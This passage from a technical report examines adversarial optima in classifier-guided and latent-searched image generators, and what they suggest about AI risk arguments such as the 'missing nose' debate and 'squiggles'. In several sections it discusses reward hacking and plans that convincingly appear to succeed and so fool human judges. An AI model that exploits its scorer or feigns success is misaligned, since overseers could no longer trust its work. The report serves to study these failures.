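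The estimate was enough for the ordinary classifier to steer the process. The results improved further when each step used a running average of the gradients, with 99% of the weight on earlier steps. With this averaging, the best FID for the target class was 13.9, better than with the noise-trained classifier. In a simpler test with pictures of sports balls, the share of baseballs rose from 30% to 91%. The classifier that guided the process was also used to measure that share, but the FID for baseballs fell from 155 to 19 as well, which is harder to explain by the classifier's errors.

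A different problem arises when the classifier becomes confident too early. The gradient of its log-probability for class c is

∇log p_c = ∇f_c − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇fⱼ,

where fⱼ is the raw score of class j. As p_c approaches 1, the sum approaches ∇f_c and the gradient vanishes. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, found that the most confident quarter of their samples stayed near certainty for most of the process, including steps when the image still lacked fine detail. For those samples, guidance had almost stopped.

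Their solution penalizes the difference between the classifier's prediction and a target that spreads 90% of the probability evenly over all classes and adds the other 10% to the chosen one. When the classifier is nearly certain, the penalty favours lower confidence, so the classifier still affects the image. With off-the-shelf classifiers and no retraining, their best version reached an FID of 2.13 on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels.

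Ordinary classifiers can therefore give useful guidance when a strong denoiser does most of the image generation. But the diffusion model used by Javid and colleagues also received the class label directly, so their FID does not measure how much class information the classifier could supply alone. Vaeth and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence on that point because their diffusion models received no class labels.

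### What robust classifiers add to guidance

Kawar and colleagues tested whether adversarial training improves guidance. For each training photograph, they added a random amount of noise, then searched for a change of up to 0.5 units that made the classifier wrong. They stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, because full attacks on very noisy images would have overwhelmed the classifier early in training. They compared the result with Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier, using the same diffusion model and the best scale for each:

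| Guidance on ImageNet, 128 by 128 pixels | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall among real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among generated ones. Adversarial training made the images more realistic but slightly less varied. The best scale for the robust classifier was 1, the value that follows from Bayes' rule, compared with 0.5 for the other classifier.

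FID may be misleading here because it relies on a network trained as a classifier. Kawar and colleagues cite Ho and Salimans's suggestion that guidance resembles an adversarial attack on that network, and so could improve FID without improving the pictures. They therefore had about 25 people judge each of 200 pairs of images, with both images in a pair made from the same class and random seed. In 61.5% of pairs, most people who expressed a preference chose the robust classifier's image, and in 31.5% most chose the other classifier's.

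Adversarial training helps here, but much less than in pixel search, where it often produced a recognizable animal instead of static. One reason is that the denoiser already supplies most of the realism. Another is that the comparison classifier was trained on noisy images, which by itself makes gradients more readable, as Kaur and colleagues found with randomized smoothing. This diffusion model also received the class label, which left less for either classifier to add.

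Robust classifiers can also refine a generator's finished images. In *BIGRoC* (2021), Ganz and Elad used one to adjust the outputs of a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, which raised the Inception Score from 9.48 to 9.61. The gain is weak evidence that the images improved, because the score also comes from a classifier.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer need for adversarial training. The paper used flow models, which turn noise into images along smooth paths that can also be run backwards. Running the model backwards from a real photograph gives intermediate images that lead to a realistic result. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these from the intermediate images of normal generation, then used its gradient to correct the generated ones. Without adversarial training, the gradients were unstable, and further corrections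 did not reliably help.

With it, five corrections lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.34 to 3.47. A second network, trained by denoising to estimate the direction of the correction directly, reached a slightly better FID of 3.37 without adversarial training.

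## What the results are said to show about trained AI systems

People who disagree about the dangers of advanced AI have drawn opposite lessons from image models. Some point out that generators routinely make faces that look entirely human, while others point out that the images classifiers score highest usually look like static. Both observations are accurate, and the dispute is over which better predicts what a capable AI system would do with a goal it had learned from data.

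### The missing nose

Writers on AI risk had long argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a goal could capture nearly all of them, omit one, and still lead to disaster. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack Davis recalls the example of a powerful agent that valued experience but had nothing like boredom, and so might fill the universe with repetitions of its single best experience.

Katja Grace questioned this claim, among others, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would threaten humanity's survival. Grace wrote that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all. But systems that learn to imitate faces from photographs don't make that kind of error. Davis gives a similar example from language. Large language models put English adjectives in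 the usual order, although their designers didn't have to program the rule. If training picks up so many unstated details of faces and grammar, it might also pick up those of human values.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Soares later explained that AI systems can work out what a face is, but the most facelike thing they can produce is not very human.

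In the online discussion that followed, "most facelike" had two meanings. For a generator, it could mean the face made from the most probable latent. Many generators take latents drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the most probable latent is a list of zeros. One participant tried the all-zeros latent with StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN, and got a normal face. For a classifier, or for the discriminator that a GAN's generator is trained against, it means the image with the highest face score. Another participant predicted that this image would look at least as strange as the DeepDream pictures, but had not tried it.

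The experiments described so far mostly support that prediction for ordinary networks and searches over pixels. But Peng and colleagues got recognizable faces by searching a generator's latents. The highest-scoring face that a generator can make may therefore look human even if the highest-scoring image overall does not.

Some critics thought Grace's comparison missed the point. They thought a highly intelligent system would certainly understand human values, and the difficulty was making it act on them. Defenders answered that early proposals required a learned model of values to serve as the goal itself, long before the system was highly intelligent. Bill Hibbard, for example, had proposed training machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then making that happiness their goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected that such a machine might fill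 the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. In this report's terms, the smiley faces would be an adversarial optimum of a happiness scorer. Success at generating faces doesn't answer that objection, because Hibbard's machine would maximize the learned model's score.

### Sampling and maximizing

Defenders of Grace's analogy say that maximizing a learned model's score is the wrong way to use it. A face generator samples from the faces it has learned to make rather than searching for the most facelike image. A classifier learns only the boundaries between categories, so there is no reason to expect the image that maximizes its score to be a good picture. DeepDream maximized a score, but modern image systems combine a model of what images look like with a scorer that identifies the wanted ones.

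On this view, the way to get a good essay is to sample from the distribution of good essays:

p(essay | good) is proportional to p(essay) × p(good | essay).

The second factor can't exceed 1, so a meaningless text that the model would write once in 10³⁰ attempts stays extremely unlikely, no matter how highly the scorer rates it.

Planning could work in the same way. A diffusion model would learn from records what tends to happen after different actions. It would generate a plausible sequence of events, while a second network scored the outcomes and guided it towards good ones, as a classifier guides an image model. Developers could then improve both networks together, as they have with image generators.

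Critics accept this description of diffusion models but doubt that it helps. They argue that people want a function that rates outcomes so they can use it to choose among them. The most probable essay is likely a single word, so it is of little use to someone who wants an excellent one. Choosing by score requires a function that accurately rates the unusual candidates a search finds, which is much harder than accurately rating typical ones.

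They also point out that guidance is itself a form of optimization, which raises a score while a prior keeps the result close to ordinary images. Developers of language models do something similar when they raise a reward while applying a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the starting model. The prior protects against nonsense by favouring typical results, at some loss of quality. The loss is small for faces, because faces are common in photographs. It could be large in planning, where the aim may be a plan better than any in the training data, because the prior would favour familiar plans over such a plan.

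A defender replied that the planning model could be retrained on its own plans, gradually making new kinds of plan typical. People also manage to plan for strange futures. This reasonably answers the complaint about quality, but retraining weakens the case for safety. In the image experiments, the generator kept the search among realistic images because its weights stayed fixed. If each round of retraining moves the prior towards whatever the scorer rated highly in the last round, the prior also learns the scorer's errors.

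The same defender noted that increasing the weight on the scorer in diffusion planners makes the plans score higher but become less realistic. Vaeth and colleagues later found something similar with faces at high guidance scales. Both sides therefore agree that enough weight on the scorer overwhelms the prior, but disagree about whether a useful system would need that much.

### Faces are easy to check

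A person can see at a glance that a generated face is wrong, but often can't tell whether a plan will turn out well. Critics therefore expect problems even if perfectly diligent human judges replace the learned scorer, because training would favour plans that look good to the judges. For a hard enough task, convincingly appearing to succeed may be easier than succeeding. The defender who proposed planning by diffusion was more optimistic about human judges, and suggested testing systems in simulations to catch deception.

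This defender also saw no reason why imperfect planning should lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones. That may be true of plans picked at random, but a search picks plans because they score highly, and overestimates raise scores. Errors that balance out over all plans will therefore lean towards overestimates among those the search selects.

The harm from a mistake also differs. If a face generator produces a grossly deformed face once in a million images, someone deletes the image, and the developers can use it to improve the model. A system that acts in the world might make a single mistake that no one can undo. Photorealistic faces demonstrate accuracy on average, which does not limit the damage from one rare error.

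### Two predictions

One critic in the discussion proposed training a diffusion model on every kind of image except those containing faces, then using a classifier to guide it towards faces. The critic predicted that good faces would be very hard or impossible to get, and that the results would be "weird and nightmarish". If it failed, that would suggest that guidance mostly selects among things the generator can already make.

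In the closest experiment described so far, Nguyen and colleagues got scrambled objects from a generator trained on natural photographs. But cutting an object into quarters and rearranging them is a crude change, while a face needs many parts in the right places. A fair test would also need a comparison run in which the same classifier guides a generator whose training data included faces. Without it, nobody could tell whether the generator or the classifier caused any bad faces.

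The critic's other prediction was that if a GAN's discriminator stopped learning while the generator continued, the generator would start to make strange, nonhuman images. Normally the two networks train in alternation, so the discriminator learns to reject images that fool it. Many reinforcement learning systems have a similar pair, an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates how good they are. Once people stop supplying labels, the critic network no longer improves, and the actor can drift towards actions that the critic network overrates.

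One reply is that the scorer doesn't have to be right everywhere if developers discard it after training and use only the policy. It only has to give good feedback on the outputs the policy produces during training, which is a much smaller task. But those outputs change as training proceeds, so it matters whether developers keep correcting the scorer, as they don't with the frozen discriminator.

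### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge offered a vocabulary for this disagreement in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at Conjecture, an AI safety company. A direct optimizer works out each answer afresh. Given a situation x and a score R, it looks for

a* = the answer a that maximizes R(x, a).

A chess program that explores a tree of possible moves before each turn is a direct optimizer. An amortized optimizer instead learns from a collection of situations and their solutions. Training looks for weights φ that minimize

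the average over (x, a*) of L(f_φ(x), a*),

where L measures how far the network's answer is from the known solution. Faced with a new situation, the network simply computes f_φ(x). "Amortized" refers to the cost, since training is expensive but the expense is spread over a great many cheap answers.

Direct and amortized optimizers behave differently as computing power grows. With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the highest-scoring answer, even if that answer is an adversarial optimum. An amortized optimizer comes ever closer to the distribution of solutions in its data. If dangerous behaviour is unlikely under that distribution, more computation should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is that the network generalizes wrongly to new situations.

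The same property limits what an amortized optimizer can do. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. The training data contain no such book, only people speculating about a solution, so a better model would imitate the speculation better. The model again trades quality for typicality, but here the tradeoff doesn't come from a penalty that developers could relax.

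Pixel search is direct optimization, and a generator that turns a random latent into a face is amortized. Latent search combines the two by searching directly, but only among images the generator can produce. Such combinations are common outside image research. AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, used a learned network to suggest moves and a tree search to choose among them. Millidge expected advanced AI to combine the two as well and rely mostly on amortization, but was highly uncertain.

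Millidge also counts many policies trained by reinforcement learning as amortized. The reward changes the weights during training, and afterwards the policy repeats and generalizes whatever earned reward, without calculating the reward of each new action. This distinction is less reassuring for reward-trained systems than for systems trained on known solutions, because policy training usually relies on a score instead of a collection of correct answers. If the policy finds outputs that fool the scorer, training treats them as solutions to be learned. Amortization limits the search when the system is in use, but by then training has already optimized the policy against the scorer.

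Millidge raises another objection in a postscript, that a trained policy may itself search. Searching is the best way to solve some problems, so training could create a direct optimizer inside a network that looks amortized from outside. Developers would then overestimate the system's safety. Millidge thought this would be difficult within a single pass through the network, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and can't easily loop or branch as a tree search does. There were already hints of a simpler kind of internal optimization, since language models can solve linear regression problems given in their input, possibly by running an iterative procedure internally.

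A search could also extend over many passes, with the model writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Conjecture's post mentions scratchpads as an arrangement designed for this. Language models now commonly write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the fixed length of one pass limits search much less than it used to. But a policy that searches does not necessarily search for a high score from the reward model. It would use whatever measure of success it had learned, and that measure would be a further scorer that nobody had trained or tested directly.

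### Squiggles

This would matter less if scorers had no serious errors to exploit. Yudkowsky and AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether scorers have such errors, in an exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes at length.

Yudkowsky expected that any function learned from labelled data by gradient descent would contain "weird squiggles" of the kind that adversarial examples expose. These are inputs that look typical of the training data but break the labelling people intended. He did not think more computing power would remove them. He also did not expect anyone to have a competitive training method free of squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence" by the time people tried to build general AI with machine learning.

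Christiano thought the problem was more likely the size of the network. The smallest network that correctly classifies every slightly altered photograph is bigger than the smallest one that gets most of them right, and it needs more data. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict that it wouldn't.

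Looking back in 2024, Davis leaned cautiously towards Christiano's view, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues had found that small changes designed to fool a robust network also changed what people saw. Davis took this as a clue that adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better methods, perhaps with more computation, could remove them.

Other results make the position look less settled. The robust networks described earlier still lose much of their accuracy under standard attacks, and many classify images that look like noise with high confidence. Robustness has improved a good deal since 2018, as Christiano's view would suggest. But Yudkowsky's prediction was about what a powerful intelligence could find, which may include errors that standard attacks miss.

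A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that adversarial training makes a network ignore particular features without correcting how it learns. The commenter also questions whether the method can be applied to human values. Adversarial training needs a defined set of permitted changes, such as up to 8/255 per pixel, but a system optimizing the world could change anything. The method also needs correct labels for the altered examples. With photographs, researchers assume that a slightly altered dog is still a dog, but they have no such rule for judging how good an unfamiliar future would be.

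Asking people to judge each case would be slow, and people may be vulnerable to adversarial examples too. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues supports both this worry and Davis's optimism, because the changes that fooled the robust network also fooled people.

A more specific reply addressed the comment's claim that networks rely too much on fine detail compared with people. When an object's shape suggests one category and its texture another, people go by shape 96% of the time. ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer, did so 87% of the time, a record for such networks. This result narrows one known difference between networks and people, but a network that relies on shape can still have adversarial examples, which may just look less odd to a person.

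Another commenter doubted that every category has a boundary simple enough to learn robustly. Whether a business plan succeeds, for instance, may depend on such tiny details that the boundary between success and failure is endlessly complicated. This hardly matters for most plans, but a search for errors would tend to find the plans where it does. Davis replied that a function from plans to profits still exists, and that failing to approximate it under attack looks like a limitation of current tools. If the commenter is right, robust image classifiers are a poor guide to whether plan scorers can be made robust, because the boundary of the category "dog" is comparatively simple.

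### Four factual questions

Much of this dispute depends on predictions about what future systems will be like. It also depends on four questions that experiments on present-day generators and scorers can address.

1. Does the generator's range contain adversarial optima? If a face generator can't produce any image that the scorer badly overrates, latent search is safe however long it runs. Grace's analogy needs something close to this, at least for the outputs that matter.
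2. Does a hard search leave the generator's usual outputs? A generator that makes good faces from ordinary latents might make very different images from latents it would almost never be given. Defenders of the analogy have evidence mainly about ordinary latents, and the critics' concern is with what a search finds beyond them.
3. What changes when the optimization adjusts the generator's weights? The generator can then learn to make things that were outside its original range. The frozen discriminator prediction is about this case, and so is any comparison with systems trained by reward.
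4. How much does a penalty for leaving the starting model protect, and what does it cost? Critics expect a penalty strong enough to prevent exploitation to rule out exceptional results as well. Their opponents think that a good enough generative model would leave plenty of room for improvement within what it considers plausible.

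## Whether a generator can itself produce adversarial images

Since at least 2018, researchers have searched the outputs of generators for images to which a scorer gives far too high a score, and several kinds of generator have produced images that were scored incorrectly.

Some adversarial images from a generator are realistic pictures that the classifier gets wrong, such as a cat in fog labelled as another animal. Others contain an odd but visible feature, such as coloured balls next to a bee. A generator that can reproduce fine detail may also produce some of the static that comes from searching over pixels directly. Better training data might correct the mistakes on realistic pictures, but static would mean that the generator was hardly restricting the search.

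### How close the errors are

When each latent number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a theorem about the bell curve shows that even a small share of errors puts one close to most latents. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used the theorem to show that a short step in latent space usually changes a classifier's answer, whether or not the new answer is wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, applied it to errors. If a share p of latents give images that the classifier gets wrong, the share of latents within a distance r of such an error is at least

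Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r),

where Φ, the reverse of Φ⁻¹, turns a number of standard deviations into the share of the bell curve below it.

If 1% of latents give an error, then p = 1% and Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so a distance of 2.33 gives Φ(0), or 50%. At least half of all latents are therefore within 2.33 units of one that gives an error, and at least 99% are within 4.65. A latent of 512 numbers typically has a length of √512, about 23 units, so changing it by a tenth of its length is often enough to produce an error. Even if only one latent in a million gave an error, at least half of all latents would be within 4.75 units of one that did.

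The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient ascent will find the error, and it doesn't specify how high the wrong score will be. A step of 2.33 units may also change the image a great deal. Errors aren't inevitable either, since a classifier that classifies every generated image correctly has p = 0. Zhang and colleagues found that the best robust classifiers were far less robust than their theory allows, so geometry alone does not explain the failures.

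### Realistic images with the wrong label

A latent search that starts from a handwritten 5 may end at a real 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" has made no mistake. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example as a changed image x̃ that the classifier no longer gives its original label y, although y is still the most probable label:

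f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y|x̃) > p(y′|x̃) for every other label y′.

Nobody can compute these probabilities for real photographs, so researchers either ask people or trust the generator to draw the class they requested.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, asked people. They trained a GAN that takes a class as well as a latent, then searched for images of one class that a classifier assigned to another. They called the results unrestricted adversarial examples, because the images did not have to stay close to any photograph. Five people labelled each image, and the search succeeded only if the majority chose the intended class:

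| Classifier | Success of small pixel changes | Success of latent search |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained, house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained, male and female faces | 20.5% | 91.1% |
| Certified, handwritten digits (older method) | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Certified, handwritten digits (newer method) | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |

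A certified classifier comes with a proof that, for most images, changing each pixel value by up to 0.1 cannot alter its answer. The proofs still held, because latent search made new images instead of slightly changing old ones. The two columns therefore measure different things, but they show that robustness near photographs did not extend to the rest of the generator's range.

The images were recognizable, but people could often tell them from real ones. When people saw an image made to fool a certified classifier next to a real one, they picked out the artificial one 77% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the digit 1, people confirmed the intended label for only 48% and 57% of the images that fooled the two certified classifiers, so the search had often spoiled the digit. Most of the errors were specific to the classifier under attack. Three other networks correctly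 labelled 93% to 95% of the confirmed digits that had fooled the adversarially trained network.

Stutz and colleagues studied the source of on-manifold adversarial examples, which are misclassified images found by searching a generator's latent inputs. Their generators had only ten latent numbers. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial ones, and the search made changes a person could describe, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Adding training images lowered both the classifier's error rate on new images and the success rate of the latent search, but hardly changed the success rate of pixel attacks. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalization errors, meaning mistakes on new images of the kind the classifier was trained for.

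Although that explanation makes the errors easier to understand, a search can exploit them just as easily. A classifier with a 1% error rate gets few random images wrong, but a search selects for the images it gets wrong.

Searching for the right prompt can make a more recent image generator produce misclassified images far more often. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, searched over the words of a prompt for Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image model, without gradients. With plain prompts for ten kinds of animal, an ImageNet classifier mislabelled 4.1% of the images. Random descriptions of the scene raised this to 36.5%, and the best descriptions they found raised it to 84.7%. Words such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" often caused errors. Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness in real photographs, so the generated images had exposed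 a gap in what the classifier had learned.

### Images that fool a detector

Deciding whether an image still shows its intended class is difficult, but a detector of AI-made images avoids this problem because it only estimates whether a picture came from a camera or a generator. Everything a generator produces is AI-made, so the detector is wrong whenever it classifies an output as a photograph.

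Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, searched the starting noise of Stable Diffusion while keeping its weights and the prompt fixed. In one test with the prompt "a photo of a cat", 164 of 200 searches from random starting points produced, within 50 steps, an image that a detector of AI-generated images classified as real. The images matched their prompts as well as before the search, with an average CLIP score of 28.18 compared with 28.05. Zhou and colleagues describe the visible changes as slight, such as differences in pose, lighting or background detail.

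On a map that places similar latents near each other, the successful latents were also scattered among the random starting points instead of forming a separate group. This fits the theorem, which predicts errors close to ordinary latents, although the map compresses 16,384 dimensions into three and could hide a difference. A filter that rejected unusual latents would probably have missed the successful ones.

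These errors are less serious than they seem from the success rate. The search stopped as soon as the detector's estimated probability that the image was AI-made fell below 50%, so it found images just across the boundary rather than ones with extreme scores. A person might also be unable to tell that the images were artificial, so many may not be adversarial optima.

### Strange but visible features

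In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used BigGAN to look for features that fool an ImageNet classifier across many photographs. They changed the generator's internal values as well as its latent, which allows images that changing the latent alone could not produce. In their most successful version, the generator made a patch that covered a sixteenth of each photograph it was pasted into.

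One patch, designed to make the classifier label bees as flies, contained coloured balls. A comparable patch made by pixel search had fine patterns and no coherent objects. To check that the balls, not some hidden pattern, were responsible, Casper and colleagues pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confident that the photograph showed a bee to 97% confident that it showed a fly, although a person would see a bee and a traffic light.

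Some patches were more ambiguous, such as one meant to look like a crane while making the classifier output "pufferfish". Casper and colleagues thought it clearly showed a crane, but also noticed colours and patterns resembling a pufferfish, which might stand out more when the patch was small. They relied on their own judgment and on a second classifier's confidence as a stand-in for human opinion, so their evidence about what people see is weaker than that of Song and colleagues. The traffic light is more convincing because anyone can recognize it.

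The classifier had learned a false association between coloured balls and flies. BigGAN could draw coloured balls, so using it as the generator made this mistake easier to understand but did not prevent it.

### Decoders that can reproduce any photograph

How much a generator restricts the search depends partly on what it was trained to do. A face generator with 512 latent numbers learns to turn every typical latent into a whole face, so changing the latent usually produces another face. The decoder in Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is instead trained to restore any compressed picture, whether it shows a face, foliage or a page of print.

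For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the compressed version has 4,096 numbers, four for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, or one for every 48 pixel values. By the earlier calculation for small steps, a gradient in a random direction would therefore keep about 2% of its squared length, compared with 0.3% for the face generator. The blocks can also change largely independently, and nothing in the decoder favours combinations that form a coherent scene. In Stable Diffusion, the denoiser favours such combinations before the decoder runs. Zhou and colleagues kept the denoiser in their search, but a search on the decoder's input leaves it out.

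In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encoded 1,000 photographs, searched for changes to the compressed versions that would mislead one classifier, and tested the decoder's output on nine. The average success rate was 89.9%, 92.4% or 98.4%, depending on which classifier guided the search. Encoding and decoding the photographs without changing the compressed versions fooled the classifiers only 10.2% of the time.

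The decoder search's changes were mostly broad and smooth, and concentrated on the objects in the pictures. They were harder to remove than the fine-grained changes made by pixel attacks. One defence adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model. After this treatment, between 64% and 88% of the decoder search's images still fooled the classifier, compared with at most 45% for the other attacks tested.

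The changes were nonetheless easy to see. Eight participants judged whether single images were original or modified. They called 91.5% of untouched photographs original, but only 19.0% of the pictures from the decoder search. The search penalized changes of more than 16/255 per pixel value but did not forbid them. The reported image quality implies a typical difference of about 20/255 from the photograph, part of which came from the compression. Some of the classifiers' errors may therefore reflect general damage to the picture. Random changes of the same size would be a fairer comparison than encoding and decoding alone. Shaar and colleagues also did not ask participants what the pictures showed, so the study does not show how often people would still have named the right object.

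The decoder made fine noise less likely but could still produce some. Local artifacts built up during the search, so Shaar and colleagues regularly smoothed the changes to suppress them. Without smoothing, the average success rate for one guiding classifier rose from 89.9% to 98.2%, but image quality fell, with FID rising from 97 to 128. More search steps had a similar effect.

### Whether robustness to pixel changes helps

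Adversarial training mostly reduces a classifier's sensitivity to off-manifold changes, which a good generator already filters out. It should therefore help most against permissive decoders and least against generators that make only realistic images. The results of Song and colleagues fit the prediction about realistic generators. The decoder results give only limited support to the prediction about permissive decoders, since the search by Shaar and colleagues still fooled adversarially trained classifiers 58% to 74% of the time, compared with 41% to 54% for the other attacks they tested.

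In theory, robustness to changes within a generator's range carries over to small pixel changes more easily than the reverse. Suppose that a classifier gives an image x in the range the same label as every other image in the range less than a distance r away. Fawzi and colleagues build a new classifier that replaces its input with the nearest image in the range and then applies the old classifier. If x is changed by less than r/2 to give x′, the nearest image in the range, x*, is at least as close to x′ as x is, so it is also less than r/2 from x′. It is therefore less than r from x and gets the same label. The new classifier thus resists every change to x shorter than r/2, including off-manifold ones, provided that it can find the nearest image. No similar construction makes a classifier that is robust to tiny pixel changes label images correctly after larger changes, such as adding fog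 to a picture of a cat.

A more direct approach is to train on the errors that a latent search finds. Zhou and colleagues retrained their detector on 6,000 such images. The success rate of new searches fell from 75% to 25%, and the average number of steps rose from 44 to 161, so the remaining errors were rarer or harder to reach. The retrained detector also averaged 94.6% accuracy on images from eight generators, up from 79.2%. Training on pixel attacks raised that average to 83.5% at most. Casper and colleagues likewise found that training on their altered images improved accuracy by an average of 42 percentage points in tests with two similar classes.

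### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds no adversarial images in a generator's range, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that adversarial training quickly stopped the method of Song and colleagues, which keeps the generator fixed, but did not stop a generator trained against the classifier. The trained generator's success doesn't show whether the original could produce adversarial images, because the fixed search may have missed some or the training may have enabled the generator to make new ones.

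Repeating the search with more steps and starting points is a basic check. If the success rate keeps rising, the earlier failures are weak evidence that the generator's range contains no adversarial images. A different kind of search also helps, because gradient ascent can stall where a search over prompts does not.

The theorem about distances allows a stricter test for generators with normally distributed latents. Researchers could draw random latents, have people check the classifier's answers, and estimate the error rate. If that rate is 1%, a perfect search that can move 2.33 units must succeed from at least half of all starting points, so a search with the same range that succeeds from only a tenth of them is missing errors.

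If the random sample contains no errors, the test has no baseline for judging the search. Ten thousand correct answers in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.03%. At that rate, half of all latents would still be within 3.5 units of an error.

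## What happens when the latent search is pushed hard

Most of the errors in the previous section lay close to ordinary latents, but a long search can also move the latent far from anything the generator was trained on. Recent experiments on diffusion models, often using scorers trained on human preferences, show that an unrestricted search does move away from the generator's usual outputs. Researchers disagree about how best to restrict the search.

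### Typical and improbable latents

A diffusion model's latent is its starting noise. In several versions of Stable Diffusion, this is a vector of 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square of each number averages 1, so the vector's length is close to √16,384 = 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Only about 2 latents in 100,000 have a length below 125 or above 131.

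Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, give the formula behind this. For a latent of N numbers, the probability of a length r is proportional to

r^(N−1) × e^(−r²/2).

The first factor measures how much space there is at that distance from zero, and the second is the density at each point. Halving the length from 128 to 64 multiplies the density by about 2^8,864 but divides the space by 2^16,383, so latents of half the usual length are about 2^7,519 times rarer. A sampler will therefore practically never draw the all-zero latent, even though it is the most probable single point. Similarly, 1,000 heads is the most likely sequence from 1,000 tosses of a coin that slightly favours heads, but it almost never occurs.

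Training therefore shows the network only typical noise, and nothing corrects what it does with other inputs. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion the all-zero latent with the prompt "black duck" and got an image with nothing recognizable in it. The all-zero latent of one GAN, by contrast, had produced a normal face. They also drew a quarter of a latent at random and used four copies of it to fill the latent. The result has about the same length as typical noise, but the image was again poor.

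Typicality matters especially for diffusion models because their latents are as large as their outputs, which in Stable Diffusion are the compressed images passed to the decoder. If the sampler adds no further noise, one can in principle run an ideal model backwards from almost any output, however strange, to a latent that produces it. The model's images look natural because the latents of strange images are improbable, so a search that ignores probability can produce strange images.

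### Direct noise optimization

Tang and colleagues' method, direct noise optimization, is latent search on a diffusion model. It looks for the noise z that maximizes

r(M(z)),

where M is the whole sampling process, with its weights fixed, and r is the scorer. The search starts from random noise and passes the gradient of the score back through every sampling step. Tang and colleagues prove that each small enough change to the noise along this gradient raises the average score until the gradient with respect to the noise vanishes. That can happen because the score has reached a peak, because changing the noise no longer changes the image, or because the score would improve only in directions the generator cannot produce.

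They distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In one, the search exploits a shortcut in the scorer, and the resulting images score highly but are barely distinguishable from the generator's ordinary output. In the other, the search leaves the set of images the generator would normally make. Their work addresses only the second kind, so even a complete solution to it would not fix the errors on ordinary-looking images described in the previous section.

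In a small example of the second kind, a diffusion model was trained to produce points spread evenly over a ring between 0.8 and 1.2 units from the centre. The score was highest at the point (1.4, 1.4), about 1.98 units from the centre. A search confined to the ring would have stopped at its outer edge, but after 1,000 steps every point had left the ring.

They then gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "black duck" and used the average pixel value as the score, so that brighter images scored higher. After about 20 steps the duck looked blue, and after 50 it was white. The score was accurate, since the image really was brighter, and a white duck is a natural picture. But the score didn't depend on the prompt, and the search had moved to an image that the generator would hardly ever make for "black duck", which is a milder failure than producing static.

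### A penalty for improbable noise

A search can make a latent improbable without noticeably changing its length. Suppose a latent consists of 16,384 numbers that average zero, and the search adds 0.07 to each. The latent moves 9 units, and its length rises only from 128 to about 128.3. But the average of its numbers is now nine standard deviations from zero.

Tang and colleagues' penalty detects changes of this kind. It divides the latent into m short pieces of k numbers and averages the pieces. If M is the length of that average, the probability that random noise would give a larger one is less than

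p₁ = 2 × e^(−mM²/2k),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With pieces of two numbers, m is 8,192, and the shift of 0.07 makes M about 0.1. The bound p₁ is then about 4 in a billion. A second bound, p₂, tests whether the numbers have the right variance and are uncorrelated within the pieces. The search maximizes

r(M(z)) + γ × average of (log p₁ + log p₂),

where M(z) is again the generated image and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over 100 random reorderings of the latent, because random noise is still random noise in any order.

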